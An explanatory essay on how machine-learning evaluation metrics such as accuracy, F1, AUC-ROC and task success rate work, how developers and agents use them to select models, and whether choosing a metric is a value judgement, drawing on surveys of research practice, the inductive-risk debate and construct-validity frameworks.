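# Evaluation metrics in machine learning: the values they encode and whether they fit the context of use

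## What evaluation metrics do in machine learning

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. An evaluation metric turns such a system's outputs on a set of test cases into a number that people use to judge the system. The best-known metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A metric and a fixed set of test cases together make a benchmark, which lets separate groups compare their systems. People outside a project use metrics to decide whether a finished system is good enough to publish or buy. Developers use them repeatedly to decide which version of the system to keep, so the choice of metric has usually shaped the system long before an outsider sees a score.

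### Outcomes, counts and the common formulas

For example, a bank may want to stop fraudulent card payments. Its developers collect past payments, each with a label from investigators marking it as fraudulent or genuine. They fit a program to most of these payments to produce the model, and hold back the rest as the test set. Because the model was not fitted to the test set, its results there give some idea of how well it will work on new payments.

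A model of this kind, a classifier, rarely returns a bare yes or no. It returns a score for each case, often a probability between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the bank blocks a payment. That cut-off is the threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the rule this way: for a case x with score s(x) and a threshold τ, the output is yes if s(x) ≥ τ and no if s(x) < τ. Lowering τ catches more fraud and also blocks more honest customers. (Confusingly, people also use "score" for the number that a metric gives to a whole system.)

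Each yes/no answer then has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a fraudulent payment that the bank blocks, and a true negative is a genuine payment that it lets through. A false positive is a genuine payment that it blocks, and a false negative is a fraudulent payment that it lets through. Suppose the test set has 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and the developers have two candidate models.

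| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 60 | 85 |
| False negatives (FN) | 40 | 15 |
| False positives (FP) | 30 | 75 |
| True negatives (TN) | 870 | 825 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The lower half of the table follows from the upper half by four standard formulas, which Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, set out together. For model A they give:

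- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = (60 + 870) / 1,000 = 0.93
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 60 / 90 = 0.67
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63

Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low when either one is low. For a model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

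Accuracy makes the models look better than they are here because fraud is uncommon. A program that blocked nothing would be right on 900 of 1,000 payments, which is 90% accuracy, but its recall would be zero. Which model ranks higher also depends on the metric, since A has better accuracy and precision while B has better recall and F1. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can look highly effective under one metric and inadequate under another, based on the same predictions.

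Model B might even be model A with a lower threshold, in which case both would have the same AUC-ROC, another popular metric. To compute it, an analyst moves the threshold through its whole range, plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged, and takes the area under the curve. This area measures how well the model ranks fraudulent payments above genuine ones, but not how well it performs at the threshold the bank sets.

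### The development loop

Developers seldom train a model directly on the metric they report. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, which requires a smooth measure of error, called a loss. Accuracy is not smooth, because it jumps whenever a single answer changes from right to wrong or back. Flores and colleagues note that practitioners therefore train on substitutes such as squared error, but often return to a metric with a fixed threshold to make the final choice between trained models.

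Developers make that choice repeatedly. They train a candidate, run it on held-back cases and compute the metric. They keep the candidate if it scores better than the current best version and drop it otherwise. Then they change something, such as the data, the design or a setting, and repeat the process. Careful teams keep a separate validation set for these comparisons and save the test set for the end.

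Suppose models A and B go through this loop, with A as the current best. A team that uses accuracy discards B and tries variations on A. A team that uses F1 adopts B and develops every later candidate from there. After fifty rounds the two teams may have quite different systems, although they began with the same model, data and ideas. Properties that the metric leaves out, such as how easily a bank clerk can explain a blocked payment, affect the result only by accident or because somebody imposed them as a separate condition.

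Developers used to run the loop partly by habit and judgement. Since AI agents (language models that take actions with software tools) began to run it, developers have had to write it down as explicit instructions, which makes the selection easy to see. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent the task of improving the design of an image-recognition model. For each experiment, the agent read its research log, proposed a single change with a written reason, edited the code, submitted the training job and read the main metric. If the result beat the current best, the agent kept the change; otherwise it restored the old code. The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments in about ten weeks, using some 2,400 hours of processor time.

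The rule kept only changes that immediately improved the metric, an approach computer scientists call greedy hill-climbing. It therefore discarded any change that would help only in combination with another before the two could be tried together. The agent favoured small, incremental ideas, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mostly to the rule and only partly to the agent's own caution after bold ideas failed. They inferred this from a single run of one agent on one problem, and did not rerun it under a different rule.

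In a blunter version, reproduced in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), agents building medical models are instructed to reset the code and delete the saved model if their latest run scores worse. A run that goes more than ten minutes over its time budget also counts as a failure, so speed is a condition that somebody chose to add outside the metric. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent one metric and a training script, with at most five minutes of training per attempt. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, an article in the trade press, the agent found 20 ways to lower the model's error on held-back data, in a project that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned. Because a fast loop like this is effective, it matters more whether its one metric is the right one.

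### Judging a method and judging a system

The right metric depends on what the reader wants to know. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares the question "is this a good model?" with "is this a good glass?" A parent who wants no broken glass on the floor and a host who wants to impress the boss over wine will pick different glasses, and neither can answer the question without specifying the use and the goal.

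Evaluation in machine learning can serve two purposes. A learner-centric evaluation judges the learner, meaning the method that produces models. For example, a researcher with a new training method wants to know whether it beats older ones, and may discard the particular model once the paper is written. An application-centric evaluation judges a particular model for a particular use, to predict what will happen when it is deployed alongside the people and software already in place.

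The same technical choice can suit one purpose but not the other. Someone comparing learning methods has good reason to draw test cases from the same source as the training cases, because this isolates the ability to generalise from examples. The bank has less reason to trust such a test, since fraudsters change their tactics and next year's payments will not resemble last year's. The bank must also act on a threshold, while a researcher may care only about how well a method ranks cases. For that reason, Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether the AUC-ROC is better left to learner-centric work. To a researcher, robustness mostly means how well a method works with flawed or shifted training data, while to someone deploying a model it means whether small changes in an input alter the output when they should not.

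None of this makes learner-centric evaluation defective, but problems arise when a developer borrows a metric from a research paper and treats a high score as evidence of fitness for use. According to this analysis, that inference rests on six simplifying assumptions.

### What researchers report

Hutchinson and colleagues coded 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Among those 195, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, 74 reported F1 or closely related measures of overlap, and 175 used test data drawn in the same way as the training data. Hutchinson and colleagues rarely found scores broken down by group or kind of case, and they found no analyses of fairness. They interpreted this pattern as a sign that researchers in both fields were mostly pursuing learner-centric goals.

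Their sample predates today's language models, but the preference for accuracy lasted. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the metrics for yes/no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which concerns fairness and accountability, with a share above half at both. At CHIL, a health conference, the AUC-ROC was most common. Researchers at FAccT favored accuracy as those at ICML did, which suggests that an interest in social effects does not by itself change which metric people report.

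For systems that write text, the counterpart of accuracy is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals a reference answer. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, from conferences up to 2024. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% used exact match, and 40.7% used it as their only metric. Human ratings were used in 13.0%, and scores from another language model acting as judge in 17.1%. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

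Papers on open-ended writing use different evaluation methods, and those methods are changing quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Two old ones, BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, remained among the most common. Model judges went from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, passing human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. Model judges do not seem to be displacing human evaluation, however. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one.

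Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found a similar level of human evaluation for 2025 in an overlapping set of conferences. By their counts, the share of papers on long-form text that included human evaluation was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The share fell in 2025 even though the number of these papers with human evaluation rose from 573 to 872, because the total number of papers on long-form text more than doubled.

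The usual metric for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, is the task success rate, the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the primary metric for agents, and *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, reports that it is also the most common. What counts as success varies by benchmark. On τ-bench, for example, an agent succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one and the agent has passed on the required information. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score of this kind.

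Measures of what happens to users are less common. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to 2025. It found technical metrics in 83% of them, safety measures in 53%, human-centred measures such as trust or usability in 30%, and economic measures in 30%. Only 5% followed a system over time. These percentages are best treated as rough, because the paper also reports technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, which is hard to reconcile with 83% overall. The ordering is still plausible, since a script can check whether a task succeeded but measuring trust requires surveying people.

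A reader also needs to know how much a score might vary by chance. Model A's accuracy of 93%, measured on 1,000 payments, has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so another thousand payments could easily have given 92% or 94%. Of the 195 papers examined by Hutchinson and colleagues, 31 reported a significance test, used to check whether chance could explain a difference, and 26 gave error bars. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of language-model benchmarks, a similarly low share. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for agents because each run is expensive. *FlyAOC* (2026), a paper on agents that curate a fruit-fly database, lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, whose papers report single figures without formal confidence intervals.

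The papers also often do not name the quality that a metric stands for. When Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of automatic metrics by hand, their two annotators found a stated quality, such as fluency or factual accuracy, in only 21% to 36% of them.

Reports of scores also often omit the conditions that produced them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two reports that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. The two had used different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers they then examined disclosed what it cost to run the models. That sample is small and had a single auditor, but a far larger audit found similar gaps. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*,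 collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of the 181 cases, which a buyer who saw only one of the scores could not have known.

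## Whether choosing a metric is a value judgement

Which of the bank's two fraud models is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a missed fraud does c times as much harm as a wrongly blocked payment. If each wrongly blocked payment counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 30 + 40c for model A, which makes 30 false positives and 40 false negatives, and 75 + 15c for model B, which makes 75 and 15. Model B is therefore better when c is above 1.8. Accuracy counts every error equally, which amounts to setting c at 1.

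The bank cannot work out what c should be from the 1,000 test payments. It can look up what an average fraud costs it, but not how much a customer's embarrassment at a shop till should count against that. Setting c therefore requires a value judgement, which is a judgement about what matters and how much, and facts alone do not settle it.

Critics of machine learning often say that metrics "encode values". This could mean any of three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

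### Intentions, trade-offs and effects

People who call the choice of a metric a value judgement may mean that somebody chose it because of a value. For example, a manager might pick recall because they believe fraud victims come first. Finding out whether this happened requires asking the people involved or reading what they wrote at the time. Often there is no such reason to find, because the team reported accuracy out of habit.

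They may instead mean that the metric implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone intended it, which can be shown with algebra alone. For example, a bank that ranks its models by accuracy acts as if c were 1, even if nobody there has thought about c.

A person's motive for a choice can differ from the justification for it. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Z. B. Ward. A politician votes for better healthcare benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company, but tells the public that he wants to reduce inequality. His motive is money, but the reason he gives may still be a good one. Similarly, whether a team picked a metric out of habit or with the best intentions doesn't determine whether the metric suits its use.

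The remaining possibility is that the effects of using the metric favour some aims or people over others. If the bank keeps model A, more fraud gets through, and perhaps elderly customers suffer most of it. Only data from actual use can show that. Ward regards the general claim as nearly empty, since any choice that risks practical harm affects something people care about. The claim becomes informative when someone shows who gains and who loses.

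*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of what researchers say they value, though it is now dated. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, line by line, and identified 59 values that the papers presented as merits. The most frequent were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the field treats accuracy, generalisation and novelty as central and safety as marginal. The study is good evidence of what researchers thought would impress their readers, at least in the most cited papers. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because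 a paper that never mentions harm may still use a metric that suits its application.

### The argument from inductive risk

The main philosophical argument concerns the implied trade-off. Richard Rudner made it in 1953 about science in general, and Carl Hempel later supplied the name "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. Rudner's argument has four premises:

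1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so any acceptance may be a mistake.
3. Scientists therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question when the mistake could hurt people.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements simply by doing science. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, gives a machine learning version of the argument. An image-recognition program that detects people could be used to switch on the lights in an office, where 75% accuracy would be annoying but acceptable. The same program in a self-driving car would need to be nearly perfect. The evidence about the program could be identical in both cases, and only the consequences of a mistake would differ.

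The argument covers the final decision to accept a conclusion, but developers choose a metric much earlier. Heather Douglas extended it in 2000 by pointing out that scientists also face inductive risk when they accept methods, data and interpretations. A choice of method can make one kind of error more common and another rarer, and people may still not have noticed this when the results are in.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies this to classifiers, using the example of a bank that sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. The bank can wrongly reject a good customer or wrongly accept a bad one, and its developers enter a cost for each error in a table called a cost matrix. The training procedure then looks for the model with the lowest total cost. The developers set a higher cost for wrongful rejections if the bank cares more about winning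 business than about security, and a higher cost for wrongful acceptances if it cares more about security. The same training data yield different models in the two cases, and the developers cannot tell from the data which cost matrix is right. For a cancer test, developers would normally give a missed case a much higher cost than a false alarm, because a missed case delays treatment and a false alarm leads to more tests.

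However, Karaca accepts that comparing predictions with labels is purely factual once people have agreed on a metric and a test set. A manager who most wants to stop fraud and one who most wants to avoid annoying customers will both compute an accuracy of 93% for model A, but deciding whether 93% is good enough requires a value judgement.

Karaca calls the choice of a suitable metric purely epistemic, meaning that it rests on knowledge alone. Karaca's reason is that F1 and the ROC curve can deal with unequal errors and accuracy cannot. But a developer who drops accuracy for this reason has already judged that the errors matter unequally. F1 does not reflect that judgement either because, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives leaves it unchanged.

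The philosopher Justin Biddle makes a similar case about programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In Sterkenburg's summary, Biddle finds value-laden choices in at least six stages: framing the problem, choosing data, weighing accuracy against explainability, picking a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose once the program is in use. Only some of these choices involve a metric, but picking a conception of fairness clearly does.

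The standard example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a risk score for each defendant. Johnson recounts that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed over 7,000 uses of it and found that the program falsely marked black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and more often gave white defendants a low score in error. Researchers then proved that, outside trivial cases, no score can be equally accurate within each group and also have equal rates of false positives and equal rates of false negatives, so anyone who evaluates such a program has to give up at least one of these.

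Both sides of the dispute based their arguments on the harm that errors cause. Critics stressed that false alarms harm black defendants, who already fare worse in the courts. Defenders replied that judges would probably be more biased without the program. More data might settle the defenders' claim, but it could not settle how much weight each kind of error deserves.

### Values inside the algorithm

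Johnson argues that values enter the mathematics of a project as well as the choice of problem and the use of the output. Many people accept the last two but regard the mathematics as neutral. Johnson's argument applies even to an imaginary superhuman engineer with no selfish interests. Any set of data fits many patterns, so the engineer needs further rules for choosing among them, such as a preference for simple models. Those rules also need a justification, and Johnson thinks the engineer will end up appealing to the program's purpose and social setting.

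A second version of the argument holds that a neutral-looking rule can take on the values of the place where people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Researchers had treated the male body as the standard case to keep things simple. This example is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who cared only about accuracy would also have objected to the dose.

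Choosing the loss function used in training is a clearer example of a value judgement. Ideally, the function matches the real loss from a wrong prediction. That loss may be of money, time or health, so a developer who writes one formula for it has to decide which kinds of loss count.

Sterkenburg finds parts of this reasoning too quick. If the data leave a gap, beliefs about the subject may fill it, so social values need not. The example is a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers knew that a stroke means much the same wherever it appears in an image. They built this into the structure of the model because it is true of handwriting, and the program generalised better as a result. Theorists who study learning rules in general also have reasons that do not depend on any particular social setting.

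Yet Sterkenburg accepts that other considerations enter in practice. The same designers trained with squared error because it was convenient for a method that needed a smooth loss, not because of anything they knew about handwriting. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this kind of convenience belongs with ethical and social values.

These objections apply less to choosing a metric than they might seem to. Sterkenburg treats the loss function and any fairness criterion as part of stating the problem, and directs the objections at the next step, in which an algorithm solves it. Choosing a metric belongs mostly to the first step. Sterkenburg also largely sets aside the argument from inductive risk, while noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of its kind.

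### Leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let the people who have to act decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor thinking of giving it to a child and a vet thinking of giving it to a monkey face very different consequences if the vaccine is bad. A scientist who declares it safe once and for all has to apply one standard to both, which needlessly puts their interests in conflict. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences they face.

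A political argument also supports this division of labour. Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes the worry that scientists who build their own values into results narrow other people's options without their consent. A software company that fixed a threshold for every bank would be doing the same.

Machine learning seems well suited to Jeffrey's proposal, because a classifier can return a probability and let the user choose the threshold. Johnson notes that the guide to COMPAS assigns the program to the first of five steps in handling a case and leaves the rest to practitioners. A judge could use the same score to decide on bail or on who should get help staying out of trouble.

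Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that p is the right degree of confidence, and may be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects that calculating a probability still requires accepting some data, background knowledge and a statistical model. Jeffrey may have been less committed to the view than his reputation suggests, since he saw "great difficulties" in it, as Sterkenburg notes.

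Johnson concedes that computers might come closer than people to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's defenders need. But most machine learning programs go on to classify cases and trigger decisions, and studies suggest that risk scores influence judges. Even if the user is formally responsible for setting the threshold, the program's output may determine the decision in practice.

Choosing a metric raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide which model's probabilities to use. Take ten payments that turn out to be fraudulent. Model C gives each of them a 60% probability of fraud. Model D gives nine of them 95% and the tenth 0.1%. Two common measures, both lower for better forecasts, disagree about which model did better:

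| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (the Brier score) | 0.160 | 0.102 |
| Mean logarithmic loss | 0.511 | 0.737 |

The squared error on a fraudulent payment is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to fraud, so it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic loss is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, and under this measure D's one confident mistake outweighs its nine good forecasts. Both measures are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability, so wanting honest forecasts is not a reason to choose one over the other.

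The choice between C and D can be settled by what the bank will do with the probabilities. If it blocks every payment above 50%, C catches all ten frauds and D catches nine. If it blocks only those above 90%, D still catches nine but C catches none. The Brier score in effect averages the loss from errors over all thresholds, which is also a way of weighting them.

Jeffrey's reply is therefore still good advice about reporting, because a developer can provide probabilities without fixing a threshold for everyone. But choosing between C and D still requires a judgement. If the developer gave the bank both models with their full results, the bank would have to make that judgement. Choosing between two models requires weights unless one does at least as well as the other at every threshold that matters.

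Dressel defends the possibility of value-freedom by another route. Imagine an ideal scientist deciding whether to use a certain model in a study, when p is the probability that the results will be true. She can use the model and get a true result or an error, or leave it out and miss a truth or avert an error. If each outcome has a value, using the model is worthwhile when p exceeds the threshold

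t = (averted error − error) / (averted error − error + truth − missed truth).

If a true result is worth 1, an error −3 and the other two outcomes 0, then the threshold is t = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. These numbers may combine benefits to science with benefits to everyone else. Dressel gives the scientific benefits a weight of T and the others a weight of 1 − T. If T = 1, the scientist ignores everything outside science and still gets a threshold, so she doesn't have to use social values.

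Dressel answers the objection that ignoring the outside world is itself a value judgement. Dressel replies that it commits the scientist only to the view that she may ignore effects on the outside world, which anyone who believes in value-free science already holds. Similarly, a funding agency is allowed to ignore how a rejection affects an applicant's career, but not to set out to ruin that career.

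The reply works for a scientist whose aim is knowledge, but it is little help to the bank. A fraud filter exists to prevent losses and spare customers trouble, and setting T = 1 would defeat both purposes. Dressel concludes that even in science, the ideal scientist could avoid taking social values into account but should sometimes do so.

### Six assumptions behind a single score

Inductive risk concerns the relative seriousness of errors, but a score leaves out other things as well. Hutchinson and colleagues identify a chain of six assumptions that leads from understanding a model in its setting to computing its accuracy on a sample. They illustrate these assumptions with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

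| Assumption | What remains to evaluate | What an evaluator of the pantry app may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: only results matter | The app's usefulness in its setting | Whether the developers obtained their data ethically and involved blind people in the design |
| Abstraction from context | Usefulness, judged from photos, answers and true products | Whether a person can step in when the model is unsure; whether users start buying the products it recognises best |
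| Input myopia: the photos no longer matter once the model has answered | Answers and true products | Whether uncommon groceries cause more errors, which would affect people with medical diets or less common cuisines |
| Quantifiability | An average of one number per answer | The dignity of greater independence; whether to count each user or each photo equally |
| Equivalent failures | The share of right answers | The difference between confusing two pasta shapes and confusing foods when one could set off a dangerous allergy |
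| Valid test data | The share of right answers on the test photos | Whether the photos have the lighting, focus and framing of pictures that blind people take |

The argument from inductive risk bears most directly on the fifth row. A team could fully accept it, give allergy mistakes a hundred times the weight of pasta mistakes, and still have the other five problems. Fairness studies that compare recall between groups also only partly improve on accuracy. They look at the inputs again and separate the kinds of error, but keep the other four assumptions.

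Evidence can test some of these assumptions better than others. The developers could check whether the test photos resemble those of real users by collecting photos from blind people. But they cannot use evidence to settle whether the right unit to count is one photo or one person. The quantifiability assumption raises a more basic problem, because some harms may have no common scale.

It seems a little unfair to blame the metric for the first assumption. No score on test photos could show whether the developers treated their data workers decently, and a team can look into that separately. The risk is that nobody will, because the score looks like a complete answer. Hutchinson and colleagues grant that evaluators cannot always avoid every assumption, and ask that they state and examine the ones they make.

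### Where the claim is weakest

The claim that choosing a metric is a value judgement is weakest when researchers compare methods without a particular use in mind. If they test two training methods on a standard set of digit images, mistaking a 3 for an 8 harms nobody, so there are no harms to weigh. Johnson sets aside algorithms that have no connection to real-world use. The researchers still have to pick a metric, and knowledge alone may not determine which one. But if every such convention counts as a value judgement, the term no longer distinguishes choosing a formula from deciding who gets hurt. Values become relevant again when someone uses the result to pick a model for a hospital or a bank.

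A value judgement also doesn't affect the choice when one model is better in every respect. If both kinds of error do some harm, a third fraud model with 20 false positives and 10 false negatives would beat both A and B for any value of c. The bank's managers could then disagree about how much fraud and customer service matter and still choose the same model.

Even when there is a real trade-off, people can disagree about values and still rank the models the same way. One of Dressel's conditions for the debate is that a value judgement counts only if it significantly affects the final result. The choice between models A and B changes at c = 1.8. If one manager sets c at 5 and another at 50, both should choose B. If they set it at 1 and 3, they should choose different models, and further testing on the same payments won't settle the disagreement.

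## Stating the purpose and choosing what to measure

The bank can count a model's mistakes only because investigators have labelled each payment as fraudulent or genuine. Suppose a caller tricks a customer into sending money to a thief. The customer authorised the payment, so an investigator may well label it genuine. A model could then let every such payment through and still have perfect recall. Whether this matters depends on what the bank wants the model to do, so the first task is to write that down before comparing metrics.

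The statement of purpose should name the decision the model will inform. "Detecting fraud" is too vague, because a bank might block a suspicious payment, text the customer or queue the payment for a clerk to check. Wrongly blocking a payment does more harm than sending a needless text. The statement should also name whoever acts on the output. If a clerk can check 200 payments a day, the bank needs to know how many of the 200 highest-scoring payments are fraudulent, and the rest of the ranking hardly matters. The people affected may include some who aren't the bank's customers, such as a shopkeeper who loses a sale when a payment is blocked.

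The bank also needs to record what would happen without the system. A filter that catches 60% of fraud is much better than no filter, but worse than clerks who catch 70%. Finally, the bank has to set the period over which it will judge success. Customers may take weeks to notice a fraud, and someone whose card fails three times may not close the account until the next year, so a one-week test would miss both.

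The developers must then turn this statement into something a program can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides the work into three choices: what to predict, which inputs to use and which cases the predictions should cover. The thing to be predicted, called the target or label, also limits what every metric can measure, because metrics compare predictions with labels.

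### From a concept to a number

Many purposes involve a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or the usefulness of an answer. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and they call a measurable quantity that stands in for it a proxy.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe two steps for turning a broad concept into a metric. People first choose a conception, a specific interpretation of the concept that suits the context, by asking why the concept is worth having there. They then break the conception into measurable elements, decide how much each should count, and give reasons for those weights.

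One of their examples, from work by Baumann and Loi, concerns fair insurance premiums. Insurance exists to spread costs, but there are two conceptions of how to do so fairly. Under "risk solidarity", everyone in a group shares the risks equally, so a sick person pays no more than a healthy one. Under "chance solidarity", only people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so young drivers might pay more if they crash more often. An auditor with the first conception would check whether premiums differ at all. One with the second would check whether they differ between people at similar risk, so the same price list could pass one audit and fail the other.

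Buijsman and Veluwenkamp warn that a single metric seldom captures a whole concept. An employer who hired by lottery would give everyone an equal chance, but most people would also want the procedure to consider merit. Choosing the conception is the difficult part of the method. In their loan example they use John Rawls's theory of justice, and they acknowledge that the only defense of this choice in the analysis they rely on is Rawls's influence. Two careful teams could follow both steps and choose different metrics, though each could see where their choices differed.

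Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the route into four levels, using a framework from the social sciences. Their main example is measuring how far a language model's output demeans social groups:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. A team might pick women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. It might then define the extent of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur.
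3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting, such as annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the results.
4. The measurements are the numbers that the team gets by applying the instruments to a sample of outputs.

Separating the second level, the definition, from the third, the instruments, lets people who cannot read the code argue about the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, came with only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers hired for them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

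### Evidence that a measurement is valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. No one knows the true amounts of demeaning text, so the counts can't be checked against them and the evidence for validity has to be indirect. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question | What a team might find for demeaning text |
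|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and procedure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the procedure follow it? | Disabled people want "inspirational" on the list; an audit finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total |
| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of validated measures of the same or a similar thing? | Annotators' counts agree with those of a program trained to find the same patterns |
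| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of other things? | The counts are high for some text that is merely hostile |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what people already know about the construct? | Outputs with high counts draw more complaints from users |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related things outside the definition? | High counts tend to follow prompts that mention the chosen groups |
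| Consequential | What happens because people measure in this way? | A filter based on the counts also removes advice that members of these groups wanted about their own lives |

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Face validity is a matter of opinion, and convergent validity can mislead when two measures share a fault. For example, annotators and a program could agree perfectly while both overlooked slurs. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measurement, which can be harmful even when the measurement is accurate. Anyone choosing a metric needs to know about that harm as well.

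In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) treat validity as a property of the inference a user draws from a score. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. The user defines the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, and gathers evidence for and against them. Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another, and where the evidence is weak, the user narrows the inference.

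Stronger conclusions from a test score need more assumptions. A bank can conclude that a fraud model will have about the same error rate on new payments from the same source if the test payments were not used to build the model, were drawn independently from that source and are numerous enough. To conclude that the model will cut next year's losses, the bank must also assume that the labels cover the frauds it cares about, that thieves will not change their methods much and that staff will act on the output. The score is not evidence for any of these further assumptions.

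### A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks for this kind of reasoning. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and experts read these and kept 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims. To test consistency, they coded 46 of the papers twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

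The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness", which has many possible meanings. About 59% of all the articles therefore gave either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted an argument that the task was realistic as evidence. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the usual way to check convergent validity.

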